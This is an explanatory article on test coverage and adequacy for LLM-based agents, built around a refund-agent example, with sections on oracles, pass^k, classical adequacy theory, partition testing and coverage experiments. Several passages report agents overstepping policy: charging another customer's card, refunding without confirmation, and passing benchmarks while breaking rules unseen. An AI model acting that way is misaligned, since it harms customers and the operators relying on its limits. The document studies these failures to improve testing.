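# Test Coverage and Adequacy for AI Systems: Testing Beyond the Scripted Path

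## What a passed test shows and what it leaves out

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as it should. Nobody can try every input, so every team needs some way to judge when its tests are thorough enough. Engineers have worked on this problem, called test adequacy, since the 1960s. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made it harder. A program built on an LLM accepts any sentence a person can type and may give different answers to the same sentence. Many of these programs are now agents, which answer in text but also use tools to take actions such as querying a database or issuing a refund.

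*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides every test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and an oracle, which determines whether the output is right. The oracle may be a rule, a reference answer, a person, or another model acting as judge. It is usually the hard part, because for many programs nobody knows the right answer in advance. A test case is one such test, with its input and expected result. A test suite is all the test cases a team runs against a system.

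### A refund agent with one test

Consider an online shop whose customer-service agent handles refunds. Under its instructions, the order must belong to the customer asking, the item must be under 30 days old, and the customer must confirm before any money moves. One of the agent's two tools looks up an order by its number, and the other refunds an order to the card used to pay for it.

The shop has written one test. A polite customer reports that a kettle arrived cracked and gives the order number. The agent looks up the order, finds that it belongs to the customer and is 12 days old, and offers to return $40 to the original card. The customer accepts, and the agent calls the refund tool. The oracle then compares the database with the expected result and finds one refund of $40 against the right order, so the test passes.

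This is the scripted path, or happy path, the expected sequence of steps in which the user cooperates and nothing goes wrong. Teams that automate such a test often have a second language model, called a simulated user, play the customer. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for testing customer-service agents, describes how its simulated user behaves by default. The simulated user states its task at the start, supplies the facts it has when the agent asks for them, explicitly confirms when asked to, and ends the conversation once the agent has completed or refused the task.

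An agent could ignore all three of the shop's rules and still pass this test. It could skip checking who owns the order, because this order was the customer's. It could ignore dates, because the kettle was only 12 days old. It could also fail to wait for confirmation, because sending the $40 a moment earlier leaves the database in the same state. The test shows that the agent can complete a refund, but gives no evidence that anything would stop a refund that breaks the rules.

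Each rule matters only in conversations that the shop did not write. The ownership rule matters when someone asks about another person's order. In a run that Quan and colleagues describe, a user named Alice asks an airline's agent to add a checked bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. Its instructions required it to identify the user, and the booking tool required a reservation number, but neither required the reservation to be the user's. The 30-day rule matters when a customer with a 45-day-old kettle says it came "a few weeks ago", because an agent that takes the customer's word for it will give the refund. The confirmation rule matters when a customer asks how much a refund would be and the agent treats the question as a request.

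Coverage is the share of a listed set of items that a test suite exercises, and an adequacy criterion is a stated rule for when a suite is thorough enough, such as "every item on the list has at least one test". Whether measuring coverage would have revealed the gap to the shop depends on what is on the list. If it holds the lines of code in the refund tool (structural coverage), the single test may run nearly all of them. If it holds the three rules (requirement coverage), the test touches every one, and the shop could report 100%. But a common rule of thumb in software testing is to write two tests per requirement, one where the rule permits the action and one where it forbids it, and the shop has covered only three of those six items. If the list holds the kinds of customer and situation that the agent may meet (input coverage), the test covers one entry in a list with no natural end.

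### Why a pass may mean little

A pass may mean little because nobody tried the situation that matters (as with the 45-day-old kettle), because nobody tried it often enough, or because the oracle couldn't detect the fault. The difference is important because more runs won't cover a missing situation, and adding situations won't fix an oracle that can't detect the fault.

Repetition matters because the same conversation can end differently on two runs. Suppose the shop adds a test with the customer who only asks how much a refund would be, and the agent wrongly pays it in one run of twenty. A single run of that test has a 95% chance of passing. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of simulated retail and airline tasks, proposed a measure of reliability called pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over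 tasks. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 61% on the retail tasks when k was 1 and about 25% when k was 8.

Those scores are old and the model has long been overtaken, but they show why repeated runs matter. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, the agent would have passed all eight runs on only about 2% of tasks. The actual figure was higher, so the agent must have been close to certain to pass some tasks and unreliable on others, and running each task once could not have shown which were which. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score this consistency separately from success, as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. An agent that always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that passes half the time scores 0. Across 15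 models and 24 months of releases, their overall reliability score, which includes consistency, rose much less than accuracy did. The next section covers the statistical question of how many clean runs justify how much confidence.

The blind oracle is the least obvious of the three problems. The shop's oracle uses only the final database record, which can expose a breach of the 30-day rule because it holds the order date and the refund date. To detect a breach of the ownership rule, the oracle also needs the requester's identity, because the entry is the same whether or not the rightful owner requested the refund. The record doesn't show confirmation, so to check that rule the oracle needs the trace, the full record of the run with its messages, tool calls and changes of state.

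Yao and colleagues built τ-bench around a comparison of final databases because it is fast and objective and allows for the many different conversations that can lead to one correct result. They also wrote that a pass might be "necessary but not sufficient", and gave the example of an agent that issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. Quan and colleagues later measured how much such a check misses by testing three customer-service agents from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, on two models. Of the runs that broke a business rule, 60% on one model and 59% on the other could not be detected from the final state. Some of those runs left the database unchanged, and the others wrote a state that a compliant run could also have produced.

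*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used a model to check runs that τ-bench had scored as successes for breaches of policy, false statements and neglected requests. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model tested, contained at least one of these faults. The judge seems reliable, since the researchers reviewed all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks by hand and upheld about 94% of them. The percentages are a weaker measure of harm, though, because a misquoted policy counts as much as a forbidden payment. In a trace from Sharma, Barke and Zorn's *Willful Disobedience* (2026), an airline agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings and earned a perfect score, but broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. It also never checked that the cancellations had gone through. Few customers would mind the broken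 rule, but the missing check could matter a good deal if the cancellation tool failed silently.

It is sensible to check both the trace and the final record, because some errors appear only in the record. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of customer-management tasks, includes a run in which the agent's reply, its actions and their order all passed, and only the database showed a duplicated checkout. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses both kinds of evidence for 30 of its business tasks, comparing the database and also applying a yes-or-no criterion to the agent's final reply.

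Trace checks can be too strict. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that tests requiring an exact sequence of tool calls are brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test designers did not foresee. For the refund agent, this suggests an oracle that checks only that no refund call comes before an explicit yes.

### How an agent differs from an ordinary program

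An ordinary refund page would enforce the shop's three rules in code. It would list only the orders on the customer's own account, compare two dates, and require a click on "Confirm" before making the payment. A tester could try an item at 29 days and another at 30 and be fairly sure how the page would treat one at 45, because the same comparison runs every time.

An agent's input is open-ended, so a customer can phrase the same request in many ways. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a failure of robustness if "cancel my subscription" works and "end my plan" does not. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, add that the response depends on the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. An agent may therefore handle the fourth message of a chat correctly or incorrectly because of the second. Many replies can also be correct, so an oracle that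 compares the text with one expected answer will reject good ones.

The output also varies for the same input. A language model produces text by drawing each next word from a set of probabilities. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but this does not remove it. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites measurements in which ChatGPT wrote meaningfully different code for identical requests at temperature zero.

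The rules themselves are written as sentences for a model to read, and they can be ambiguous. "The item must be under 30 days old" doesn't specify whether the count starts at purchase or at delivery. A programmer would have to decide that once, but a model may decide it again in each conversation. Quan and colleagues note that an agent may follow a rule in one conversation and break it in another, depending on the phrasing, the context and the course of the exchange.

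Developers can enforce some rules in code instead of relying on the model to follow them. In τ-bench, using a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile produces an error, but the agent has to work out for itself how many bags a passenger must pay for. If the shop's refund tool checked that the order belonged to the customer, code would enforce the ownership rule and ordinary tests would be enough to check it. The confirmation rule is harder to enforce in code because it depends on what the customer meant.

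Finally, an agent's behaviour can change even when the shop's code doesn't. Most companies rent their model from a provider, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that the provider can alter the model or its safety policies without changing the version number or the address the company sends requests to. Announced upgrades are also risky. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a prompt, the written instructions to the model, as a behavioural specification that a newer model may interpret differently.

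A passed test applies only to the combination of model, instructions and tools that was tested. Xu and Wu put 900 benchmark questions to successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average rose on all three benchmarks, by 1.9 to 7.3 percentage points. Yet on each benchmark, between 5.0% and 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse, which they defined as a statistically significant drop of at least 20 points in the success rate. Xu and Wu tested single questions, but Quan and colleagues saw something similar in conversations with agents. They changed the model while keeping the instructions and tools fixed, and found violations of 89 specifications on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 on Qwen-3.8-Flash. Those totals exclude the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which DeepSeek's model broke more often, in 69% of basic tests compared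 with 32% for Qwen's.

### What scripted tests are good for

An agent that refused every refund would never break any of the shop's three rules, but it would fail the scripted test. Anthropic advises teams to test both where a behaviour should occur and where it should not. In its example, a team that tested Claude's web search only on questions that call for a search could end up with a model that searches for almost everything. Similarly, a team that tested only with hostile or ineligible customers could end up with an agent that refuses almost every refund.

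Scripted tests are also an easy way to catch regressions, things that used to work and no longer do. Anthropic recommends a regression suite with a pass rate close to 100%, so that any drop signals a fault. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services, 2026) describes how to make such tests cheaper and repeatable by replacing the live model with prepared replies. For the shop, such a test could establish that the refund tool receives the right order number whenever the model supplies it, but not that the model will respect the 30-day limit, because the live model takes no part in the test. Ma and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that conventional tests remain effective for the ordinary code around the model.

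Mughal and Bilal observe that a regression test whose oracle is the system's current behaviour catches later changes but not bugs that are already present. If the shop's agent has never checked ownership, a test based on a recording of its present behaviour will keep passing when the agent skips that check.

Testing a live model once before an update and once after is also not enough. Xu and Wu cite a study of small open models in which single-run comparisons missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and raised false alarms on 25% of those that had not. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers to keep the model version fixed where the provider permits it, and to rerun the suite after every update. Many developers seem to do neither. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications that had to switch models because a provider was withdrawing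 the one they used. Only 4.5% of the developers' notes on those changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, and 11% of the changes added at least one line of checking code.

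## What theory says about when testing is enough

Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved a theorem that seems to contradict him. It states that a program is correct if it passes a test suite chosen by an adequacy criterion that is both reliable and valid. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, defines these properties roughly as follows. A criterion is reliable for a program if either every suite that satisfies it exposes a failure or none does. It is valid if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one suite that satisfies the criterion exposes it.

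Gargantini's lecture slides in *Fondamenti teorici* describe a function that should double its input but mistakenly computes x × x instead of 2 × x. The two expressions give the same result when x is 0 or 2.

- "Test only with 0 and 2" is reliable, because every such suite passes. It is not valid, because none of those suites finds the bug.
- "Test with any numbers from 0 to 4" is valid, because a suite containing 3 finds the bug. It is not reliable, because a suite of 0 and 2 also satisfies it and finds nothing.
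- "Include at least one number that is 3 or more" is both, because every such suite finds the bug.

To prove the theorem, suppose a program passes one suite that satisfies a reliable and valid criterion. Because the criterion is reliable, the program would pass every suite that satisfies it. Because the criterion is valid, a program with an error would fail at least one of those suites. So the program contains no error.

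Nobody could have known to write the third criterion without already knowing the bug. The same criterion would have been useless if the function had gone wrong only at −7. Having just one of the two properties also means little. Zhu and colleagues report, citing later work by Weyuker and Ostrand, that every criterion has at least one of them for any given program. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error that none of the criterion's suites can find, so all the suites pass, which makes the criterion reliable.

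### Why no procedure can produce a suite that proves correctness

Running every possible input would satisfy both properties, but it is impractical even for tiny programs. A function that adds two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 possible 20-word messages, and the shop's refund agent accepts messages of any length.

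William Howden proved in 1976 that no algorithm can find, for every program, a finite test suite that is enough to show whether the program is correct, even though such a suite always exists. If the program is wrong, one input that exposes the error is enough, and if it is right, any suite will do.

No algorithm can produce, for every program and specification, a finite test suite whose success proves the program correct. This follows from the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it eventually stops. For any program M, we can write a second program that accepts a number x, runs M for x steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. If the specification is that the output is always 0, the second program is correct only if M never stops. An algorithm that could always produce a finite suite whose success proved the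 second program correct would let us determine whether any M stops by running the suite, which contradicts Turing's proof.

Tests can prove more if the tester knows what could be wrong. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that a finite set of inputs is enough to show that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set of programs. The expected number of inputs is at most the logarithm of the number of programs in that set. For the doubling function, a tester who knew that the programmer had written either 2 × x or x × x would need only the input 3. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a language model might misapply a refund policy.

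*Test Case Selection and Adequacy*, a textbook chapter by Pezzè and Young (2007), concludes that adequacy criteria are useful for finding what is wrong with a test suite. A suite is inadequate if no test checks that the agent treats 12-day-old and 45-day-old items differently, but a suite that includes such a test may still be bad. Gargantini's slides repeat Pezzè and Young's analogy with building codes, in which nobody buys a house just because it is up to code, but a buyer might well avoid one that isn't. The slides also include an absolute-value function that simply returns its input. A single test with the input 1 executes all of its code and passes, even though the function is wrong for every negative number.

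Goodenough and Gerhart's 1975 definitions also assume that a program behaves the same way each time it runs. If an agent fails one run in twenty, the same suite can pass once and fail the next time, so a criterion can be unreliable even if only one suite satisfies it. The statistics later in this section therefore matter much more for agents than for the programs those definitions were written for.

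### Weyuker's axioms

In *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, Weyuker (1986) gave up on finding a perfect adequacy criterion and proposed eight axioms that any sensible criterion should satisfy. Two of them seem obvious. The empty suite is never adequate, and adding tests to an adequate suite never makes it inadequate (monotonicity).

If a monotonic criterion also requires the program to pass every test in the suite, no incorrect program can count as adequately tested. Suppose a suite satisfies such a criterion for a program with a bug, and we add an input that triggers the bug. By monotonicity the larger suite is still adequate, but the program fails it, which the criterion forbids. Weyuker concluded that adequacy should describe how thorough the tests are, regardless of whether the program passes them. Pezzè and Young's definition, however, does require all the tests to succeed.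 Weyuker's version seems more useful for an agent, because a team wants to know that its suite is thorough even when the agent is failing parts of it.

Another axiom, applicability, is that every program should have some adequate test suite. Requiring full coverage of statements, branches or paths violates this axiom, because programs often contain code that no input can reach. One of Gargantini's examples squares a number and then checks whether the result is negative. If a suite exercises 80% of a program's branches, the other 20% may need more tests or may be unreachable, and no algorithm can distinguish the two in every case. A list of situations to test an agent on can also include impossible ones. For example, a shop might list "refund to a different card" although its refund tool can only pay the original card.

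Three of the axioms bear directly on systems made of a model, its instructions and its tools:

- *Anticomposition*: testing each part adequately may not be enough to test the whole. Suppose the order tool writes 5 April as 05/04, and the model reads it as 4 May. The tool passes its own tests, and the model correctly applies the 30-day rule to every date it understands. Together they refund an item that is too old.
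- *Antidecomposition*: testing the whole adequately may not be enough to test each part. Weyuker's example is a sorting routine inside a program that only ever gives it data already in order. If the shop later connects its refund tool to a second agent, its old tests may never have sent the tool the kind of request that the new agent makes.
- *General multiple change*: two programs of the same shape, differing only in details such as constants, may need different tests. If the shop cuts its limit from 30 days to 14, a suite with items aged 12 and 45 days still has one on each side of the limit. But an agent that went on using 30 days would pass both tests and refund a 20-day-old kettle.

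The axioms rule out bad criteria better than they identify good ones. Of five published criteria that Weyuker examined, only two satisfied all eight of the 1986 axioms. Lecture slides by Memon describe an absurd criterion, "Gödel adequacy", that also satisfies all eight. It gives every program a unique code number and counts a suite as adequate if that number is among the inputs, regardless of what the program does. Weyuker added three axioms in 1988 to exclude unsuitable notions of adequacy, but Zhu and colleagues report that critics still doubted whether axioms could usefully compare the criteria people actually use.

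### When one criterion is stricter than another

Researchers usually rank criteria by subsumption. Criterion A subsumes criterion B if, for every program, every test suite that satisfies A also satisfies B. Branch coverage, which requires a test for each outcome of every decision in the code, subsumes statement coverage, which requires only that each line run. For the refund agent, requiring two tests per rule subsumes requiring one.

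Tests that meet a stricter criterion do not always find more bugs. Pezzè and Young illustrate this with a short routine that collapses repeated spaces in text. A single test on a string without spaces executes every line, which satisfies statement coverage. Branch coverage also requires a repeated space, but one test can still satisfy it. The routine crashes on an empty string, which neither criterion requires testing. Pezzè and Young add that if every suite satisfying a weaker criterion is guaranteed to find some fault, so is every suite satisfying a stricter one that subsumes it, but that practical criteria guarantee too little for this to matter much.

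A looser criterion can even do better by luck. Suppose the agent wrongly accepts items that are exactly 30 days old. A suite with two tests per rule, using items aged 12 and 45 days, misses the fault. A suite with one test per rule finds it if that test happens to use an item aged 30 days. Frankl and Weyuker proved in 1993 that a stricter criterion isn't always better at finding faults. Zhu later showed that this depends on how testers work, as his survey with Hall and May explains. If they pick tests without looking at the criterion and use it only to decide when to stop, the stricter criterion does give a better chance of finding a fault, partly because it makes them run more tests. If they write tests to satisfy the criterion, it may not. Experiments are needed to show how well coverage predicts fault finding in practice.

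### Random tests against tests by category

Many criteria amount to dividing the inputs into categories and testing each one, which the literature calls partition testing. The alternative is to ignore the categories and draw inputs at random. In 1984, Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos published simulations suggesting that partition testing often works no better than random testing, although it seems obvious that it should.

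Their model is simple. Suppose a share $p_i$ of all inputs falls in category $i$, and the program fails on a fraction $\theta_i$ of the inputs there. The overall failure rate is then $\theta = \sum_i p_i\theta_i$. The chance that $n$ random tests find at least one failure is

$$P_{\text{random}} = 1-(1-\theta)^n,$$

and the chance with $n_i$ tests in each category is

$$P_{\text{partition}} = 1-\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{n_i}.$$

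Duran and Ntafos drew the categories' failure rates from various distributions. In one, a category had a 2% chance of having a failure rate of at least 98%, and otherwise its rate was below 4.9%. They found that 100 random tests did better than 50 partition tests. They considered this a fair comparison because random tests take less work, since nobody has to work out the categories. Hamlet and Taylor thought the result counterintuitive, but their more extensive simulations in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990) largely confirmed it.

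The refund agent example shows what these results depend on. Suppose 2% of conversations involve someone asking about another person's order, and the agent wrongly issues a refund in half of them but makes no other mistakes. Its overall failure rate is 1%. The shop can run at most 50 tests.

| How the shop chooses its tests | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| 50 random conversations | 39% |
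| Ten categories, five tests each, one category being requests about other people's orders | 97% |
| Ten equally common products, five tests each, with the fault equally likely for each product | 39% |
| Ten products, five tests each, where kettles make up 91% of conversations and all the failures | 5% |
| 100 random conversations | 63% |

Dividing tests into categories helps a lot if one category isolates the fault. Categories by product don't help when the fault is unrelated to the product. They make testing less effective when most of the failures are in one big category that gets only a tenth of the tests. This fits Hamlet and Taylor's conclusion that partitions are more valuable when testers base them narrowly on the failures they expect. For the shop, this means dividing conversations by what might make the agent break a rule, such as who owns the order, how old the item is, and whether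 the customer has agreed.

Others have defended partition testing. Chan, Chen and colleagues (1995), in *Practical Considerations In Using Partition Testing*, describe a proof that partition testing does better than random testing when the number of tests in each category is proportional to its size. The reason is the inequality between weighted arithmetic and geometric means:

$$\prod_i(1-\theta_i)^{np_i} \le \Big(\sum_i p_i(1-\theta_i)\Big)^n = (1-\theta)^n.$$

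The left side is the chance that proportional testing misses every failure, and the right side is the chance that random testing does. The two are equal when all categories fail at the same rate. The gain can be modest. In the shop's case, proportional testing would assign one of the 50 tests to requests about other people's orders, which would raise the chance of finding the fault from 39% to 50%. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), from Bell Labs, calls some of the earlier conclusions against partition testing incorrect.

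The two sides disagree partly because they measured different things. Duran and Ntafos measured the chance of finding failures with a given budget. Hamlet and Taylor's harshest verdict was about how much confidence a team can draw from tests that all pass. For that purpose, they found that partition testing "as usually practiced has little value". Markos Tsoukalas and colleagues asked a similar question in a 1993 analysis (summarised by Zhu and colleagues), but weighted each failure by its cost. They found that partition testing makes confidence easier to achieve, though random testing can do much better in some cases, especially when each category gets only one test.

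Tsoukalas and colleagues also worked out how to divide the tests when none of them fails. The number of tests in each category should be proportional to how common the category is times the cost of a failure there. If refunding the wrong person costs the shop 20 times as much as any other mistake, requests about other people's orders should get 14 or 15 of the 50 tests, even though they are only 2% of conversations. This seems the most useful result of the debate for an agent that moves money, because it gives a principled reason to test rare but costly cases heavily.

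### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent passes every test. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a record 5% of the time is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is approximately 3/n. This approximation, often called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

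| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

Fifty clean runs are compatible with an agent that fails about one customer in 17. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the shop needs 2,995 runs without a failure. The bound means that an agent with a higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is lower, since that would also depend on what the shop had reason to believe beforehand.

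One failure in 50 runs raises the upper bound from 5.8% to 9.1%. If the shop then changes the agent's instructions to fix the problem, it has a different agent, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. If the shop reruns only the test that failed, it can't report 50 passes out of 50 for the new agent, because the other 49 passes came from the old version.

The bound also covers only the failures that the oracle can detect. If the shop's oracle missed 60% of failures, like the final-database check that Quan and colleagues examined, the upper bound on the true failure rate after 50 clean runs would be about 14.5%. The runs may also not be independent. If a test leaves a refund in the database and the next run starts from there, the second result depends on the first.

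### Runs of one script and runs that resemble real use

The most common way to misread a clean record is to apply it to conversations that weren't tested. If the shop runs its cracked-kettle conversation 50 times without a failure, it has good evidence that the agent handles that conversation correctly at least 94% of the time, but no evidence about how it handles customers with 45-day-old kettles. If conversations like the script make up 70% of the agent's work, the agent could fail in all the others, and the 50 clean runs would be compatible with an overall failure rate of about 34%. Running the script 3,000 times without a failure would only lower that to about 30%.

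The bound applies to real use only if the shop draws its test conversations at random from the operational profile, which describes how often different inputs occur in real use. Fifty clean runs drawn this way support an upper bound of 5.8% on the share of real conversations that go wrong. In the standard procedure, described in a set of course notes called *Choosing Tests*, testers determine the profile, generate test data that match it, run the tests while recording the time between failures, and estimate reliability once they have observed enough failures.

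The first step is the hard one because use changes. The same notes give the example of the US Interstate highways, which were designed for travel between cities but filled with commuters because they let people live far outside the city where they worked. A refund agent could change its own profile in a similar way. If word gets around that it accepts "a few weeks ago" as proof of age, more people will say it. People trying to trick the agent are a more extreme case, since they will repeat whatever worked last time, however rare it was when the shop measured the profile.

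Weyuker thought that adequacy criteria should ignore the operational profile. She imagined developers who test a text formatter only for writing letters, because they expect only secretaries to use it. A manager then gives the "adequately tested" program to programmers. She observed that features nobody is expected to use tend to get used anyway, and that users are entitled to expect every part of a program to work.

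Without a profile of real use, the shop can't turn test results into a failure rate that customers will experience. But tests drawn from a profile include few rare situations. If one conversation in 500 is about another person's order, a sample of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including one. An agent that wrongly pays out in every such conversation would have an overall failure rate of 0.2% from this problem, and a random test of that size would probably miss it even if run perfectly. The shop needs a sample that resembles real use to estimate how often the agent fails, and separate tests of rare situations where a failure would be expensive. It shouldn't combine the two into one pass rate unless it weights each result by how common the situation is in real use.

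### One success or success every time

Pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, expresses the same failure rates in a way that makes unreliability easier to see. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass^k is $p^k$. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 0.43, so it is more likely than not to fail at least once in eight attempts.

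A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or $1-(1-p)^k$. For the same agent, pass@8 is 99.999999%. Researchers often use pass@k for programs that write code, where it can make sense because a developer can generate eight versions, run the tests and keep one that works. A customer can't choose the best of eight refund attempts. If an agent refunds seven customers correctly but sends the eighth customer's money to a stranger, the seven successes don't help the eighth customer. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero for any agent that sometimes fails, so confusing the two could make a poor agent look nearly perfect.

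Pass^k can mislead when it is averaged over tasks. Suppose an agent always completes nine of ten tasks and always fails the tenth. Its average success rate and its pass^8 are both 90%. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has the same average but a pass^8 of 43%. This second agent is probably harder to improve, because it can fail unpredictably on any task, while the first has one fault that somebody can find and fix.

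Estimates of pass^k from a small number of runs are also very noisy. The τ-bench formula calculates the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is 90% and the shop runs it ten times. With ten successes the estimate of pass^8 is 100%, with nine it is 20%, and with eight it is about 2%. Over many sets of ten runs, the estimates average out to the correct 43%, but no single set gives an estimate close to that. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise in a benchmark score, but a shop that cares about one task can't do this.

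A perfect score deserves the same suspicion. Eight clean runs give an estimated pass^8 of 100%, but by the bound in the previous table, they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%, which would make the true pass^8 only 5%. After 50 clean runs, the shop could be 95% confident that pass^8 was at least 62%.

### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

None of these measures says whether testing has found most of the *kinds* of failure. A shop that has seen its agent skip the ownership check, miscount days and misread a date would like to know whether something else is waiting. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to his wartime colleague Alan Turing, gives an answer. The chance that the next run shows something new is approximately

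$$\frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs so far and $f_1$ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

For example, suppose that in 500 runs the agent has shown 12 kinds of failure, five of which appeared exactly once. The estimate is 5/500, so the next run has about a 1% chance of showing a new kind. The other seven kinds and the overall failure rate don't affect the estimate.

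Failures already seen can help estimate the chance that the next run will show a new kind. The reasoning is to treat each of the 500 runs in turn as if it had come last. That run would have shown something new if its failure appeared in no other run, which is true of exactly five of the 500. So 1% of the runs would have shown a new kind of failure, and the next run probably has about the same chance of doing so. New kinds are likely to be rare if every known kind has turned up many times, but if most have turned up only once, testing is far from complete, however many runs it took.

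Marcel Böhme brought this idea into software testing in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018). Ecologists had long used such estimates to judge how many species a survey had missed. Böhme applied them to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input counts as a sample, and a "species" is something the input can reveal about the program, such as a path through its code. The estimate gives the chance that the next input will reveal something new, which helps testers decide whether to keep fuzzing.

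The method assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same source, and a team testing an agent can easily break both assumptions. The estimate applies to real use only if the 500 conversations came from the operational profile. A team that ran one script 500 times would learn only how likely that script was to produce a new kind of failure. The source also doesn't stay fixed if a tester keeps changing the conversations to look for trouble, or if the team updates the model halfway through.

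Someone also has to decide what counts as one kind of failure, preferably before looking at the results. If the shop treats "accepted a 45-day-old kettle" and "accepted a 50-day-old toaster" as different kinds, it will have more kinds that appear once, and so a higher estimate, than if it counts both as "ignored the 30-day rule". If one run can show several kinds, the formula estimates the average number of new kinds per run, which may be a little higher than the chance of seeing any new kind.

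With only five kinds of failure seen exactly once, the estimate is rough, and the true chance could easily be half or twice as large. The estimate is even less reliable when it is zero. If 500 runs produce no failures, $f_1$ is zero and so is the estimated chance of a new kind of failure, but the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 0.6%. Good–Turing estimation is therefore most useful for an agent that is still failing in a variety of ways. It also does not estimate how serious the next new failure will be.

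## Experiments on coverage of code and neurons

Researchers have run many experiments on whether test suites with higher coverage find more faults. Most of the older ones concern ordinary code, such as the refund page that would enforce the shop's three rules without a model. Suppose the page's code checks all three rules in a single decision and pays the refund only if the request meets them all. The main coverage criteria for code require different numbers of tests for that decision.

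| Criterion | What the tests must do | Fewest tests for the refund decision |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every line | 1 |
| Branch (or decision) coverage | Produce each outcome of every decision | 2 |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | 4 |
| Modified condition coverage | Try every combination of true and false conditions | 8 |

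A single successful refund runs every line. Branch coverage also needs one refused request, which could be about someone else's order, so a page that allows refunds for 300 days instead of 30 could pass both tests. MC/DC needs one valid refund and three requests that each break a single rule, which together test every rule both when it is met and when it is broken. The US aviation standard DO-178B requires MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software. But even MC/DC doesn't require a test for a rule the programmer forgot to write, because it takes its conditions from the code.

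Mutation testing measures how well a suite detects faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the suite on each one. If any test fails on a mutant, the suite has "killed" it. One mutant of the refund page might accept items that are "at most 30 days old" instead of "under 30 days old", and the four MC/DC tests would kill it only if one of them used an item exactly 30 days old. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills, leaving out those that behave like the original. For example, if a loop counts up from 0 by ones and stops when the count equals 10, changing the condition to "at least 10" makes no difference, so no test can kill that mutant.

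### Comparing suites of the same size

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code. For each program, they made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, drawing the tests at random from those the developers had written. This produced 31,000 suites across the five programs. For each suite, they measured statement coverage, branch coverage and modified condition coverage, and counted how many mutants it killed.

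Across suites of all sizes, those with more coverage usually killed more mutants. The correlation, measured by Kendall's τ, was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. But bigger suites have both more coverage and more chances to kill mutants. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was always lower, and usually low to moderate. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office files, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful.

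Inozemtseva and Holmes also measured the share of mutants each suite killed among those in the code it ran. With suite size held fixed, the correlation between this share and coverage was generally low. For the database program HSQLDB, it was negative (−0.35) even before they controlled for size, because the suites with more coverage ran a lot of code without checking it well. Coverage therefore seems to be a better guide to how much code a suite reaches than to whether its tests would detect a fault there.

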